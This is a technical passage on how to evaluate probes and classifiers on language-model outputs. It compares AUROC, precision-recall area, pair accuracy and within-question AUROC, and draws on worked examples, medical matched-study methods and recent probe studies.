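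Partial AUROC is a compromise that uses more of the curve. It is the area under the ROC curve within a limited range of false-positive rates, and dividing it by the width of the range gives the average recall there. In the previous section, where true statements were the class to detect, two probes both had an AUROC of 0.75, but their curves crossed. Between false-positive rates of 0 and 0.25, their average recalls are 0.25 and 0.5, so their partial AUROCs differ. However, the result depends on the range. Between 0 and 0.5, both probes have an average recall of 0.5.

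Many researchers still report AUROC first because they are studying what a model represents rather than building a monitor. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of lie detection, gives this reason. It acknowledges that a deployed detector would need a strict limit on false positives and leaves that analysis to future work.

### The case for precision-recall curves, and the objection

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. The area under it is roughly the average precision at the thresholds that just include each positive. A random ranking has an expected area equal to the base rate, so the baseline is 0.5 on a balanced set and 0.01 when 1% of items are positive.

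Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue for precision-recall curves when negatives greatly outnumber positives. They simulated a classifier on 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, then on 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives. The ROC curve stayed the same, but at the threshold that found half of the positives, false alarms rose from 160 to 1,600 and precision fell from about 75% to about 25%. The precision-recall curve shows this fall directly, while readers of the ROC curve have to calculate it from the class sizes.

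They also tested five programs that search for microRNA genes (genes for small regulatory molecules), using 111 real genes and 13,444 other candidates. The program with the highest AUROC, 0.886, had a precision-recall area of only 0.054. The highest precision-recall area was 0.106, from a program with an AUROC of 0.772.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the common conclusion that precision-recall area is the better way to compare classifiers on imbalanced data. They write the two measures in the same form:

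AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / flagged(t)].

Both averages use the score of each positive in turn as the threshold t. FPR(t) is the false-positive rate at that threshold, flagged(t) is the share of all items that score above it, and π is the base rate. The base rate is the same for every classifier on a given test set, so only the division by flagged(t) can make the two measures rank classifiers differently. That division gives the most weight to false alarms at strict thresholds, where the classifier flags few items.

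The probe ranks four true and four false statements in the order true, false, true, true, false, true, false, false. With true statements as the class to detect, its AUROC is 0.75 and its average precision is 0.77. Swapping the second and third statements, or the fifth and sixth, corrects one true-false comparison and raises the AUROC to 0.81. But the first swap, which is nearer the top of the ranking, raises the average precision to 0.85, while the second raises it only to 0.80.

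Whether the extra weight on high-scoring mistakes is desirable depends on how the classifier will be used, not on the imbalance. McDermott and colleagues recommend precision-recall area when someone can check only a few flagged items, because mistakes near the top of the list then matter most. They recommend AUROC when missing a positive is the more serious error, as in cancer screening, because the mistakes that matter are then among the low-scoring positives. They also recommend it when the eventual use is unknown.

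Precision-recall area can also favour groups with high base rates. In one simulation, 5% of the items in one group and 1% in another were positive. The researchers repeatedly tried small random reorderings of the scores and kept the one that most increased the precision-recall area. This improved the ranking within the 5% group and worsened it within the 1% group, while selecting by AUROC improved both. On real datasets, results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates, and the bias grew as the base rates diverged. A truth classifier could have this problem if, for example, a model made false statements about law much more often than about geography.

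This objection leaves much of Saito and Rehmsmeier's argument intact. McDermott and colleagues accept that a high AUROC can give readers too favourable an impression of a classifier, but they consider this irrelevant to choosing between classifiers. For the gene search, both papers would probably favour precision-recall area, since each false alarm could lead to an expensive experiment.

### Probes tested and trained on imbalanced data

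Some probe studies keep the imbalance that occurs naturally in a model's output. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect incorrect tool calls, which are a language model's requests to other software. They excluded models with error rates of 20% or more, which left models with rates of about 9% to 16%. Most of the probes had AUROCs above 0.80. But at the threshold that caught 90% of the errors, probes on models with 70 billion parameters also flagged about 34% of the correct calls, and those on models with around 8 billion flagged 50% to 60%. If 10% of calls are wrong, a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 34% give a precision of about 23%.

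Yeats and colleagues also divided the precision-recall area by the base rate, so that a random ranking would score 1 for every model. The maximum score still depends on the base rate. A perfect probe would score about 11 on a model with 9% errors and about 6 on a model with 16%. The larger models scored about 2 points higher on average, and some of that advantage may come from their generally lower error rates. Their AUROCs were also about 0.06 higher, which base rates alone can't explain. However, each model's test set had only about 20 to 37 errors. By the Hanley–McNeil formula, an AUROC of 0.8 would have a standard error of about 0.05 or 0.06, so a gap of 0.06 between any two models would be weak evidence of a real difference.

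Separately, imbalance in the training data can improve a probe's performance. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers using only 1 to 10 positives. They compared training with an equal number of negatives to training with 1,750 negatives for spam or 340 for dishonesty. For the five best types of probe, the additional negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty, and raised recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 0.093 and 0.034 respectively.

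All of these tests used equal numbers of positives and negatives. Neither measure needs a balanced test to be fair, but balance reduces the standard error of AUROC for a given number of items. With 50 to 150 positives, the additional negatives made little difference to AUROC. They also didn't reliably help on unfamiliar data. When Tyagi and Heimersheim applied the spam probes trained on 1 to 10 positives to text messages instead of emails, the additional negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 0.031.

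## Why can AUROC and pair accuracy disagree on the same scores?

AUROC and pair accuracy can disagree because, in a fully paired set, nearly all of AUROC's comparisons are between statements about different entities, while pair accuracy uses only comparisons between statements about the same entity. So the probe in the first section could rank each city's two statements correctly and still put the false one about Agadir above the true one about Mâcon.

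### Pair accuracy and both-correct accuracy

Suppose a test set has n pairs, and that in pair i the true statement scores tᵢ and the false one scores fᵢ. Then

pair accuracy = [(number of pairs with tᵢ > fᵢ) + ½ × (number of pairs with tᵢ = fᵢ)] / n.

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, uses this formula to test whether probes can tell harmful requests from harmless ones on the same topic. Random scores give 0.5 on average. A score that ignores whatever differs within a pair gives exactly 0.5, because every pair ties. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) shows this for statements about X-rays. A pair accuracy of 0.5 can therefore mean that half of the pairs are in the wrong order or that the classifier can't distinguish the members of any pair. Schwarz separates these cases by reporting the numbers of correct, wrong and tied pairs.

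Both-correct accuracy also needs a threshold, τ, which is the same for every pair:

both-correct accuracy = (number of pairs with tᵢ > τ and fᵢ ≤ τ) / n.

A pair can only meet this condition if the true statement outscores the false one, so both-correct accuracy is never higher than pair accuracy.

The chance level of pair accuracy, the share of pairs with both labels right, depends on how the classifier guesses. Labelling each statement by coin toss gets both labels right in a quarter of the pairs on average, while labelling every statement true gets both right in none. Labelling exactly one statement in each pair true, chosen at random, gets both right in half the pairs on average. Comparing the share of pairs with both labels right to the share with both wrong is therefore more informative, because the two shares would be equal on average if the classifier had no information about truth.

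Other papers use similar names for different measures. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, test whether AI reviewers make more comments on weak research papers than on strong ones, and report a "pairwise accuracy" of 83% for the best system. They calculate it from every pairing of a weak paper with a strong one in each of four comparisons, so it is an AUROC, as they explain in an appendix. "Entity-level" can also refer to averaging, as in *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026), which averages the scores from six prompts about each entity and then ranks or classifies the entities by their averages. Neither measure shows whether a true item outscores its own false partner.

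### Splitting AUROC into two parts

With n true and n false statements, AUROC uses n² comparisons. Only n of them are within an entity, and the other n(n − 1) are between entities. If between-entity AUROC is the share of those n(n − 1) comparisons that the true statement wins, with ties counting half, then

AUROC = (1/n) × pair accuracy + (1 − 1/n) × between-entity AUROC.

With 100 entities, pair accuracy has a weight of 1% in AUROC. Raising it from chance (0.5) to 1 adds only 0.005 to AUROC if the other comparisons stay the same. In Marks and Tegmark's *cities* set, which has 748 pairs, the same improvement would add less than 0.001. AUROC on a paired set of this size therefore almost entirely measures how well the scores separate true and false statements about different entities.

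If we pair each true statement with a random false one from the whole set, every true-false combination is equally likely, so the expected pair accuracy equals the AUROC. Schwarz uses a restricted version of this shuffle to check whether the matching matters. He shuffles the harmless requests only among pairs in the same category, then compares pair accuracy on the real and shuffled pairs.

An entity with *a* true statements and *b* false ones contributes *a* × *b* within-entity comparisons. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same split to language models' answers to mathematics and science questions, with the model's certainty as the score. Although each question had hundreds of answers, 99.05% of the comparisons were between answers to different questions. For one measure of certainty, the pooled AUROC was 0.799, close to the 0.801 for answers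 to different questions but well above the 0.583 for answers to the same question.

When the numbers are unequal, the within-group results can also be averaged in more than one way. The 0.583 gives every comparison equal weight. Calculating an AUROC for each question and then averaging over questions gives 0.615. The two averages can differ a lot because the models gave 512 answers per question on average, and at that size the number of comparisons can vary widely between questions. A question with 256 right and 256 wrong answers has 65,536 comparisons, while one with 511 right and 1 wrong has 511. For one model, Gemma 4-26B, the average was 0.568 with equal weight for each question and 0.498 with equal weight for each comparison, so the choice of weighting determined whether certainty seemed to help at all in telling right from wrong answers to the same question.

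Medical statisticians face the same choice when patients come in clusters. *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data* first calculates a separate value for each cluster, using only "usable pairs", in which one patient had the event and the other did not. In a fully paired set, each entity is a cluster with exactly one usable pair, so every method of averaging the cluster values gives the pair accuracy.

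### Two probes and four entities

The example in the table shows that the two measures can rank probes in opposite orders. Each bracket lists the score of the true statement about an entity, then the score of the false one.

| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores (true, false) | (1.5, 1), (2.5, 2), (3.5, 3), (4.5, 4) | (9, 1), (8, 2), (5, 5.5), (4, 4.5) |
| Wins within entities | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
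| Wins between entities | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Pair accuracy | 1 | 0.5 |
| AUROC | 10/16 = 0.625 | 13/16 = 0.8125 |
| Highest both-correct accuracy | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Probe A always scores the true statement half a point above its partner, but the entities' overall score levels differ by at least one point. As with the topic-dependent classifier in the previous section, the statement about the higher-scoring entity scores higher in every comparison between entities, so the between-entity AUROC is exactly 0.5. No threshold can correctly label both statements in more than one pair, because each pair's scores lie entirely above or below those of every other pair.

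Probe B scores the true statement far above the false one for two entities and half a point below it for the other two. These two errors hardly affect comparisons between entities, because the true statements that score 9 and 8 are above every false statement, and the false statements that score 1 and 2 are below every true one. A probe might produce this pattern if it separated true from false statements well for famous cities but scored the false statements slightly higher for obscure ones.

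Probe A is therefore better for choosing between two candidate answers, and probe B is better for sorting unrelated statements as true or false. At a threshold of 6, probe B labels six of the eight statements correctly, while probe A labels at most five correctly at any threshold.

### How far apart the two numbers can be

Suppose k of the n pairs are in the correct order and none of the scores tie. The lowest and highest possible values of AUROC are

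minimum = k(k + 1) / (2n²)

maximum = 1 − (n − k)(n − k + 1) / (2n²).

To derive the minimum, take two correctly ordered pairs with scores (t₁, f₁) and (t₂, f₂), where t is the true statement's score and f is the false statement's. At least one of the true statements must score higher than the false statement in the other pair. Otherwise, t₁ ≤ f₂ < t₂ ≤ f₁ < t₁, which is impossible. There are k(k − 1)/2 ways to choose two of the k correctly ordered pairs, and each provides at least one win. Adding the k wins within the pairs gives at least k(k + 1)/2 wins out of n² comparisons.

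An arrangement like probe A's achieves this minimum. The correctly ordered pairs occupy score ranges that don't overlap. Any wrongly ordered pairs add no wins, because their true statements score below all other statements and their false statements score above all others.

We can find the maximum by swapping the labels. The n − k wrongly ordered pairs become correctly ordered, so by the same argument there are at least (n − k)(n − k + 1)/2 wins after the swap. Each of these wins was a loss before the swap. Probe B has two wrongly ordered pairs and therefore at least three losses. It has exactly three, so its AUROC is as high as its pair accuracy allows.

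With 100 pairs, AUROC can range from 0.505 to 1 when pair accuracy is 1, from about 0.41 to 0.99 when it is 0.9, and from about 0.13 to 0.87 when it is 0.5.

We can also use the upper bound to ask what a high AUROC guarantees about pair accuracy. Without ties,

pair accuracy ≥ 1 − √(2 × (1 − AUROC)).

An AUROC of 0.99 therefore guarantees a pair accuracy of at least 0.86, an AUROC of 0.95 guarantees at least 0.68, and an AUROC of 0.875 guarantees at least 0.5. A classifier with an AUROC of 0.85, which many researchers would consider good, can order more than half of the pairs wrongly, though only if the scores are arranged in an unusual way. To estimate the disagreement in more ordinary cases, we need a model of where the scores come from.

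### A model with entity offsets

A simple model treats each score as a sum of three parts:

score = entity offset + truth effect + noise.

The offset, such as the effect of an unusual name, is the same for both statements about an entity but differs between entities. The truth effect adds a fixed amount, here 1, to the score of every true statement. The noise varies from statement to statement.

Suppose that the offsets have a standard deviation of 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and that both are normally distributed and independent. Subtracting the false score from the true one within a pair cancels the offset. The difference has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71, so

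pair accuracy = Φ(1/0.71) = 0.92,

where Φ is again the normal probability function from the formula for AUROC. When the two statements are about different entities, the offsets don't cancel. The variance of the difference is then 2 × (2² + 0.5²) = 8.5, and its standard deviation is about 2.92, so

between-entity AUROC = Φ(1/2.92) = 0.63.

With 100 entities, the overall AUROC is 0.64. Increasing the spread of the offsets lowers it further without affecting pair accuracy.

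| Standard deviation of offsets | Pair accuracy | Between-entity AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.57 |

Researchers don't observe offsets directly, but they can measure the correlation r between the true and false scores across pairs. If the scores are normal and the two classes have the same standard deviation, the between-entity AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), as before, and

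pair accuracy = Φ(d′/√(2(1 − r))).

AUROC and pair accuracy are equal when r is zero. A shared offset makes r positive, which raises pair accuracy above AUROC. In the model with an offset standard deviation of 2, r is 4/4.25, or 0.94.

Pair accuracy falls below AUROC when r is negative, meaning that entities with unusually high true scores tend to have unusually low false ones. This can happen when the gap between true and false statements varies a lot from entity to entity, as it does for probe B, whose r is −0.93. Under the normal formula, an AUROC of 0.92 implies a pair accuracy of at least 0.84, even when r is −1. Probe B's pair accuracy is much lower because its scores are far from normal.

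In Schwarz's main set of 70 pairs, pair accuracy was higher than AUROC. Across five models, pair accuracy ranged from 0.83 to 0.93, while AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.86. Shared offsets would produce a difference in this direction, and some topics plausibly create them by making both requests in a pair look more harmful.

### Removing the offset

Subtracting each pair's average score from the scores of both its members removes the offset. In the earlier example, the two statements about Agadir scored 0.9 and 0.7, and the two about Mâcon scored 0.5 and 0.3. After subtraction, each true statement scores 0.1 and each false one scores −0.1, so a threshold of zero labels all four correctly. The same threshold labels both members of any pair correctly if the true one had the higher score, so both-correct accuracy equals pair accuracy when there are no ties.

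This works only if the classifier has both statements at test time. Someone checking only "Agadir is in Ecuador" has no pair average to subtract. The method also relies on knowing that exactly one of the two statements is true. If a user supplied "Agadir is in Ecuador" and "Agadir is in Peru", which are both false, one would almost certainly get a positive score, and the classifier would label it true.

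Results after subtraction therefore don't show that a probe can judge single statements. In the model with an offset standard deviation of 2, subtraction raises the between-entity AUROC from 0.63 to 0.98. This is higher than the pair accuracy of 0.92 because each comparison now uses four of the original scores, so the noise partly averages out. For a user with only one statement, the classifier's AUROC would still be about 0.63.

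One possible workaround is to write variants of the sentence, for example by replacing Ecuador with several other countries, and subtract their average score from the original's. This estimates the offset without knowing which statement is true. But the estimate could be poor if the replacement countries themselves tend to raise or lower the score.

### What class accuracies leave open

Both-correct accuracy can differ from ordinary accuracy as well as from AUROC. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 80 of 100 true statements and 80 of their 100 false partners, so its ordinary accuracy is 80%. Its both-correct accuracy can be anywhere from 60% to 80%. It is 80% if the 20 mistakes on true statements and the 20 on false ones fall in the same 20 pairs, and 60% if they fall in 40 different pairs. It would average 64% if the mistakes were independent.

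Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, prove the general result. If a₁ and a₀ are the accuracies on the two members of each pair, both-correct accuracy can take any value from

max(0, a₁ + a₀ − 1) to min(a₁, a₀).

Their pairs are two equivalent wordings of the same logic puzzle, so both have the same right answer. The proof also applies to a true statement and its false partner, because it depends only on whether each answer is correct. On puzzles about which people stand in front of others, GPT-5-mini was right about 70.0% of the time on one wording and 72.0% on the other. With those accuracies, it could have gotten both wordings right in anywhere from 42% to 70% of pairs, and it did so in 54.6%.

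The exact relation is

both-correct accuracy = a₁ + a₀ − 1 + (share of pairs with both labels wrong).

When a true-false pair shares a threshold, both labels are wrong only if the false statement scores above the threshold and the true one doesn't, which means the pair is in the wrong order. If all pairs are in the correct order, no pair has both labels wrong, so both-correct accuracy is as low as it can be given the accuracy on each class. In the example with 80% accuracy on each class, it would be exactly 60%.

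When both class accuracies are fixed at 80%, perfect ordering within pairs produces the lowest possible both-correct accuracy. With perfect ordering, a pair contains a mistake only when both its scores are on the same side of the threshold, and then it contains exactly one. The 40 mistakes therefore fall in 40 different pairs, the largest possible number.

In the model with an offset standard deviation of 2, a threshold halfway between the class means correctly labels about 60% of the true statements and 60% of the false ones. The true statement scores higher than the false one in 92% of the pairs, but the threshold labels both statements correctly in only about 20% of them.

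An offset that is the same for every entity, by contrast, changes neither AUROC nor pair accuracy, but with a fixed threshold it can reduce both-correct accuracy to zero. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) gives an example from construction safety. Zhou asked two vision-language models whether a worker was in danger, using 355 pairs of images. Each pair had the same worker pasted near an excavator in one image and far from it in the other.

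The model InternVL3.5 gave the near image the higher hazard score in 73.2% of pairs, but it labelled all 710 images hazardous, so its both-correct accuracy was zero. Qwen2.5-VL ordered 78.6% of pairs correctly and had an AUROC of 0.681, but it labelled both images correctly in only 47 pairs, or 13%. It labelled both images hazardous in 253 pairs and both safe in 45, and it reversed the labels in 10.

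A different threshold would correct a constant offset but not offsets that vary from scene to scene. Qwen2.5-VL probably had both kinds of offset. Under the normal formula, a correlation of about 0.65 between the two scores in a pair would explain the gap between its AUROC and its pair accuracy.

### The same problem in medicine

Medical researchers faced this problem when studying tests for disease. For example, a high level of prostate-specific antigen in the blood can indicate prostate cancer, but the level also tends to rise with age. A healthy man of 75 may therefore have a higher level than a man of 50 with cancer. In a matched case-control study, researchers compare each patient who has the disease (a case) with one or more people of the same age who don't (controls). A case corresponds to a true statement, a control to its false partner, and age to the entity.

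Matching balances the ages of the two groups, but it doesn't remove the effect of age from an ordinary ROC curve. That curve still applies the same threshold to everyone, and its area still includes comparisons between young cases and old controls. Janes and Pepe (2009), in *Adjusting for covariate effects on classification accuracy*, propose a covariate-adjusted ROC curve, which compares each case only with controls who have the same value of a covariate (a characteristic such as age). The height of this curve at a false-positive rate of 5% is the proportion of cases for which at most 5% of those controls score higher than the case.

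If the test works equally well at every age, the adjusted curve is the same as the curve for any one age. If it works better at some ages than others, Janes and Pepe show that the adjusted curve is a weighted average of the age-specific curves. They use the adjusted curve on data from a large study of American physicians to measure how well prostate-specific antigen detects cancer after adjusting for age.

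If we treat the entity as the covariate, the area under the adjusted curve in a fully paired set is the pair accuracy. Each true statement has only one false statement to compare with, so the share of false statements that outscore it is 0 or 1, or ½ for a tie, and the area is one minus the average of these shares. But we can't learn the shape of the curve from pairs. To find the recall at a 5% false-positive rate within an entity, we would need many false statements about that entity. Otherwise, we would need a broader covariate, such as topic, that many false statements share.

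The adjusted curve describes how well a test would work with a separate threshold for each value of the covariate. *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* gives formulas for such thresholds. They are practical when the covariate is age, because a doctor knows a new patient's age and can set the threshold using data on healthy people of that age. Setting a truth classifier's threshold for an entity would require known false statements about that entity. These may be available for the cities in the test set, but often won't be for whatever a user asks about next. A high pair accuracy with a low AUROC therefore shows that entity-specific thresholds would work well, without showing where to set them.

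Matched studies of the causes of disease also discard information about overall levels. *Identification of causal effects in case-control studies* describes how researchers use only discordant pairs, in which just one of the two people was exposed to a suspected cause. They divide the number of pairs in which only the case was exposed by the number in which only the control was.

For a classifier with a threshold, the corresponding matched ratio is the number of pairs with both labels right divided by the number with both wrong. For Qwen2.5-VL on Zhou's images, it is 47/10, or 4.7. The ordinary odds ratio, which ignores the pairing, is about 1.9. The matched ratio shows more clearly that the model responds to the worker's position, but it leaves out the 298 pairs in which both images got the same label. Those pairs contain most of the model's mistakes.

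The same idea provides a way to train a probe. Conditional logistic regression, a standard method for matched data, fits the weights θ to differences within pairs. If x₁ and x₂ are the activations for two statements, exactly one of which is true, the probability that the true one is the statement with activations x₁ is modelled as

1 / (1 + e^(−θ · (x₁ − x₂))).

Anything the entity adds equally to x₁ and x₂ cancels, as does any constant b. The training therefore rewards correct ordering within pairs. It doesn't reward putting different entities on a common scale, and it doesn't provide a threshold.

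In *Accommodating covariates in ROC analysis*, Janes, Longton and Pepe recommend adjusting for a covariate when it changes the scores of controls, as an entity offset does. When a covariate changes how well the test separates cases from controls, they model the ROC curve as a function of it. This could show whether a probe works better on famous cities than on obscure ones. When the covariate helps to predict who is a case, they combine it with the test and measure how much the test adds. The entity can help to predict truth in a set with uneven numbers of true and false statements per entity, but not in a fully paired set, where each entity has one of each.

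## When does a high AUROC come from the entity or question alone?

A classifier can have a high AUROC without separating true from false items for any single entity or question. It can do this by giving higher scores to the entities or questions whose items are more often true. Full pairing, where every entity has one true and one false statement, prevents this. Studies of whether language models answer questions correctly rarely have full pairing, since a model may get one question right nearly every time and another almost never.

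### Entity-only scores in a fully paired set

Suppose a classifier's score depends only on the entity, so that both statements about Agadir get 0.9 and both statements about Mâcon get 0.5. Each pair is a tie, so pair accuracy is exactly 0.5.

AUROC also compares statements about different entities. The true statement about Agadir scores higher than the false one about Mâcon, but the true statement about Mâcon scores lower than the false one about Agadir. For any two entities with scores g(i) and g(j), these two comparisons give either one correct ranking and one incorrect ranking, or two ties. Every comparison between entities has such a counterpart, so AUROC is also exactly 0.5.

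The proof also works when entities have different numbers of statements, as long as each has the same proportion of true ones. Suppose entity i has aᵢ true and bᵢ false statements, and its score is higher than that of entity j. When true statements from one entity are compared with false statements from the other, the true statement scores higher in aᵢbⱼ pairs and lower in aⱼbᵢ pairs. These numbers are equal when both entities have the same proportion of true statements. A dataset can therefore include a chemical element with four true and four false sentences and a city with one of each without the entity alone raising the AUROC.

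A score based only on the entity or question can have a high AUROC when the proportion of true statements varies between entities or questions. In Marks and Tegmark's *larger_than* set, statements that begin with a small number are mostly false and those that begin with a large one are mostly true. Using the first number alone as the score gives an AUROC of 0.84 on this set. Statements that begin with the same number all get the same score, so the within-group AUROC is 0.5.

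### Questions with unequal numbers of correct answers

Zhou and colleagues give a small example with two questions and ten answers to each. For the first question, nine answers are correct and all ten score 1. For the second, one answer is correct and all ten score 0.

Altogether, the ten correct and ten incorrect answers make 100 comparisons. The nine correct answers that score 1 beat the nine incorrect answers that score 0, for 81 wins. The 18 comparisons within a question are all ties, which count as half a win each, and the remaining comparison is a loss. The pooled AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.9, while the AUROC within each question is 0.5.

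Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, found a real case with the same numbers. An agent, which is a language model that carries out tasks through a series of actions, made ten attempts at each of two programming tasks. It solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that scored each attempt by its task's failure rate would have an AUROC of 0.9 for predicting failure, without using anything that happened during the attempt.

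A pooled AUROC of 0.8 can come entirely from differences in difficulty between questions. If a model answers two questions equally often and gets a proportion p of its answers right on one and 1 − p on the other, with p above one half, the best score that depends only on the question has an AUROC of p. With many questions whose proportions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best such score has an AUROC of 5/6, or about 0.83. If the model always gets some questions right and always gets the others wrong, the maximum is 1.

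Many studies collect only one answer per question, so AUROC never compares two answers to the same question and can't show whether a probe detects anything about the particular answer. One remedy is a question-only baseline, a classifier that uses only what is available before the model starts to answer. If the probe adds nothing to this baseline, its AUROC is not evidence that it detects more than the question's difficulty. The other is to collect several answers to each question and compare correct with incorrect ones.

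### Pooled and within-question results

Zhou and colleagues had five models answer questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The figures in the previous section, 0.801 for answers to different questions and 0.583 for answers to the same question, use the logit gap as the certainty score. The logit gap is how far the model's most probable next token is ahead of its twentieth most probable, averaged over the whole answer. They tried four certainty scores on each combination of model and dataset. The value for different questions was higher than the value for the same question in all 60 cases, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 47 of them.

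Some of this gap comes from questions that a model always or never answered correctly, which allow comparisons between questions but not within them. Zhou and colleagues examined this with a related measure, the share of question pairs in which the question with more correct answers also has the higher average certainty. This share was 0.740 for all questions and 0.666 for those with both correct and incorrect answers. The average AUROC within a question was 0.615, and the interval for the difference between 0.666 and 0.615 included zero. The evidence that this certainty score tracks a question's difficulty better than an answer's correctness therefore depends partly on the easiest and hardest questions.

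In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) tested the claim that a probe can predict from the first few tokens of a model's reasoning whether its final answer will be right. Bulut reconstructed a published result of this kind using 128 mathematics problems and 256 attempts at each by the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. At the fourth token, the probe's pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the published 0.84.

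He then applied the same probe within individual problems. Only 22 problems had enough variation in outcome, but they contained 94% of the failures. The within-problem AUROC at the fourth token was 0.496, with a 95% interval from 0.466 to 0.527. It was indistinguishable from 0.5 at all ten positions he tested, up to the 512th token.

The activations at the fourth token come after the whole problem statement, so they can contain information about the problem's difficulty even though the model has barely begun to reason. The pooled AUROC also fell to about 0.55 by the 32nd token. Bulut argues that the probe detects information about the problem, which fades from the latest activations as the model writes more.

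To test how well difficulty alone predicts whether an attempt is correct, Bulut scored each attempt by the proportion of other attempts at the same problem that were correct. This score uses neither the problem's text nor the model's reasoning. On 192,315 attempts by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, its AUROC was 0.873, which is within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 for published probes of reasoning. For 92% of the problems, the score was based on only one other attempt. On the problems used for the reconstructed probe, where each attempt had 255 others, its AUROC was 0.981.

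Leaving out an attempt's own result keeps the score from containing the label it is meant to predict, but it makes incorrect attempts score higher than correct ones at the same problem. If nine of ten attempts are correct, each correct attempt has eight correct ones among the other nine, while the incorrect attempt has nine, so the within-problem AUROC is 0 rather than 0.5. In the two-question example, the same effect lowers the pooled AUROC from 0.90 to 0.81. A researcher who wants a neutral comparison within problems should give all attempts at a problem the same score.

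Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used this approach on 80,036 attempts at programming tasks by agents based on three Llama-3 models. Their difficulty oracle scores each attempt by how often the same model failed the same task. It had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 and, by construction, 0.5 within a task. A predictor that used the agent's first five turns scored 0.686 pooled and 0.543 within a task.

| Score | Pooled AUROC | Within-group AUROC |
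|---|---|---|
| Certainty averaged over an answer | 0.799 | 0.583 |
| Probe at the fourth token of reasoning | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| Agent's first five turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Difficulty oracle for agent tasks | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The oracle's 0.945 doesn't show that other predictors rely on task difficulty, because the oracle uses past results that they may not have. A predictor that used only the task's text and the software project's name had a pooled AUROC of just 0.598 on the same attempts. A drop from a predictor's pooled AUROC to its within-task AUROC is more direct evidence that it relies on difficulty.

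Probes on an agent's activations had the same weakness. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested them on two other models at up to ten turns, and the probes' within-task AUROCs averaged 0.509 and 0.513. For one of the models, at every checkpoint, three simple features based on the number of tokens and turns so far had a higher pooled AUROC than the best probe, but their within-task AUROC was about 0.50.

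Attempts can still contain some information about their own outcome. Among agent attempts that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. It was also higher for weaker agents. In a separate comparison of 17 models, it was 0.832 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest, though the models differed in other ways too.

Bulut also tested directly for information within problems and found some. He subtracted each problem's average activations, which removes anything that all attempts at the problem share, and then trained a new probe. This probe was at chance at the fourth token and reached 0.556 at the 32nd. When probes were fitted to individual problems, only three of the 22 problems showed a strong early signal, and those three accounted for 84 of the 2,178 failures.

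### Checking that a verifier uses the report

Pairing can also show whether a classifier uses a particular part of its input. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* tests classifiers, called verifiers, that check an AI-written statement about a patient's X-ray against the radiologist's report and a cited passage from a reference work. A statement counts as supported only if the report agrees with it and the passage supports it.

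A patient pair consists of two examples with the same statement and passage but different patients' reports. If the statement is that the patient's heart is not enlarged, for example, one report might support it by describing a normal heart, and the other contradict it by describing an enlarged one. A verifier that doesn't receive the report has identical input for both examples, so every pair is a tie and its pair accuracy is 0.5.

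These pairs keep the sentence the same and change the facts, the reverse of the Agadir pairs. Many patients can share a statement and passage, and the study compares every supported example with every contradicted one that shares both. This gives at least 15,984 pairs per test set. In this report's terms, the study's patient pair accuracy is a within-group AUROC that weights every comparison equally.

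The study also calculates the highest AUROC that a verifier could reach without the report. It groups the examples by statement and passage, then scores each example by the proportion of supported examples in its group. This gives the maximum because a verifier without the report must give every example in a group the same score, and ranking the groups by this proportion produces the highest AUROC. The method gives 0.9 for the example with two questions and 0.5 for a fully paired set, where every proportion is one half.

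On training sets with no contradicted examples, the maximum was 1.000, so a verifier could learn to label every example correctly without using the report. Six verifiers trained on such sets had patient pair accuracies between 0.496 and 0.587 on the main test set. Verifiers trained on the study's largest training set, which included contradicted examples, scored between 0.897 and 0.927.

Adding contradicted examples lowered the maximum AUROC only slightly, to between 0.963 and 0.995 on three training sets. One reason is that these sets also contain unsupported examples, whose passage doesn't support the statement, and a verifier can reject those without the report. Suppose supported, contradicted and unsupported examples occur in the ratio 1:1:2. If a verifier without the report ranks supported examples above unsupported ones and ties them with contradicted ones, its AUROC is (1 + 1 + ½)/3,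 or 0.83. Another likely reason is that some combinations of statement and passage occur only once. The method then scores the example by its own label, which no real verifier could know.

An AUROC above the maximum attainable without the report shows that a verifier uses the report, but a verifier with a lower AUROC may also use it. The researchers built a similar test for statements about allergens, with a recipe in place of the report. Their verifier had an AUROC of 0.934, below the 0.968 attainable without the recipe. But its accuracy on pairs that differed only in the recipe was 0.792, so it was using the recipe.

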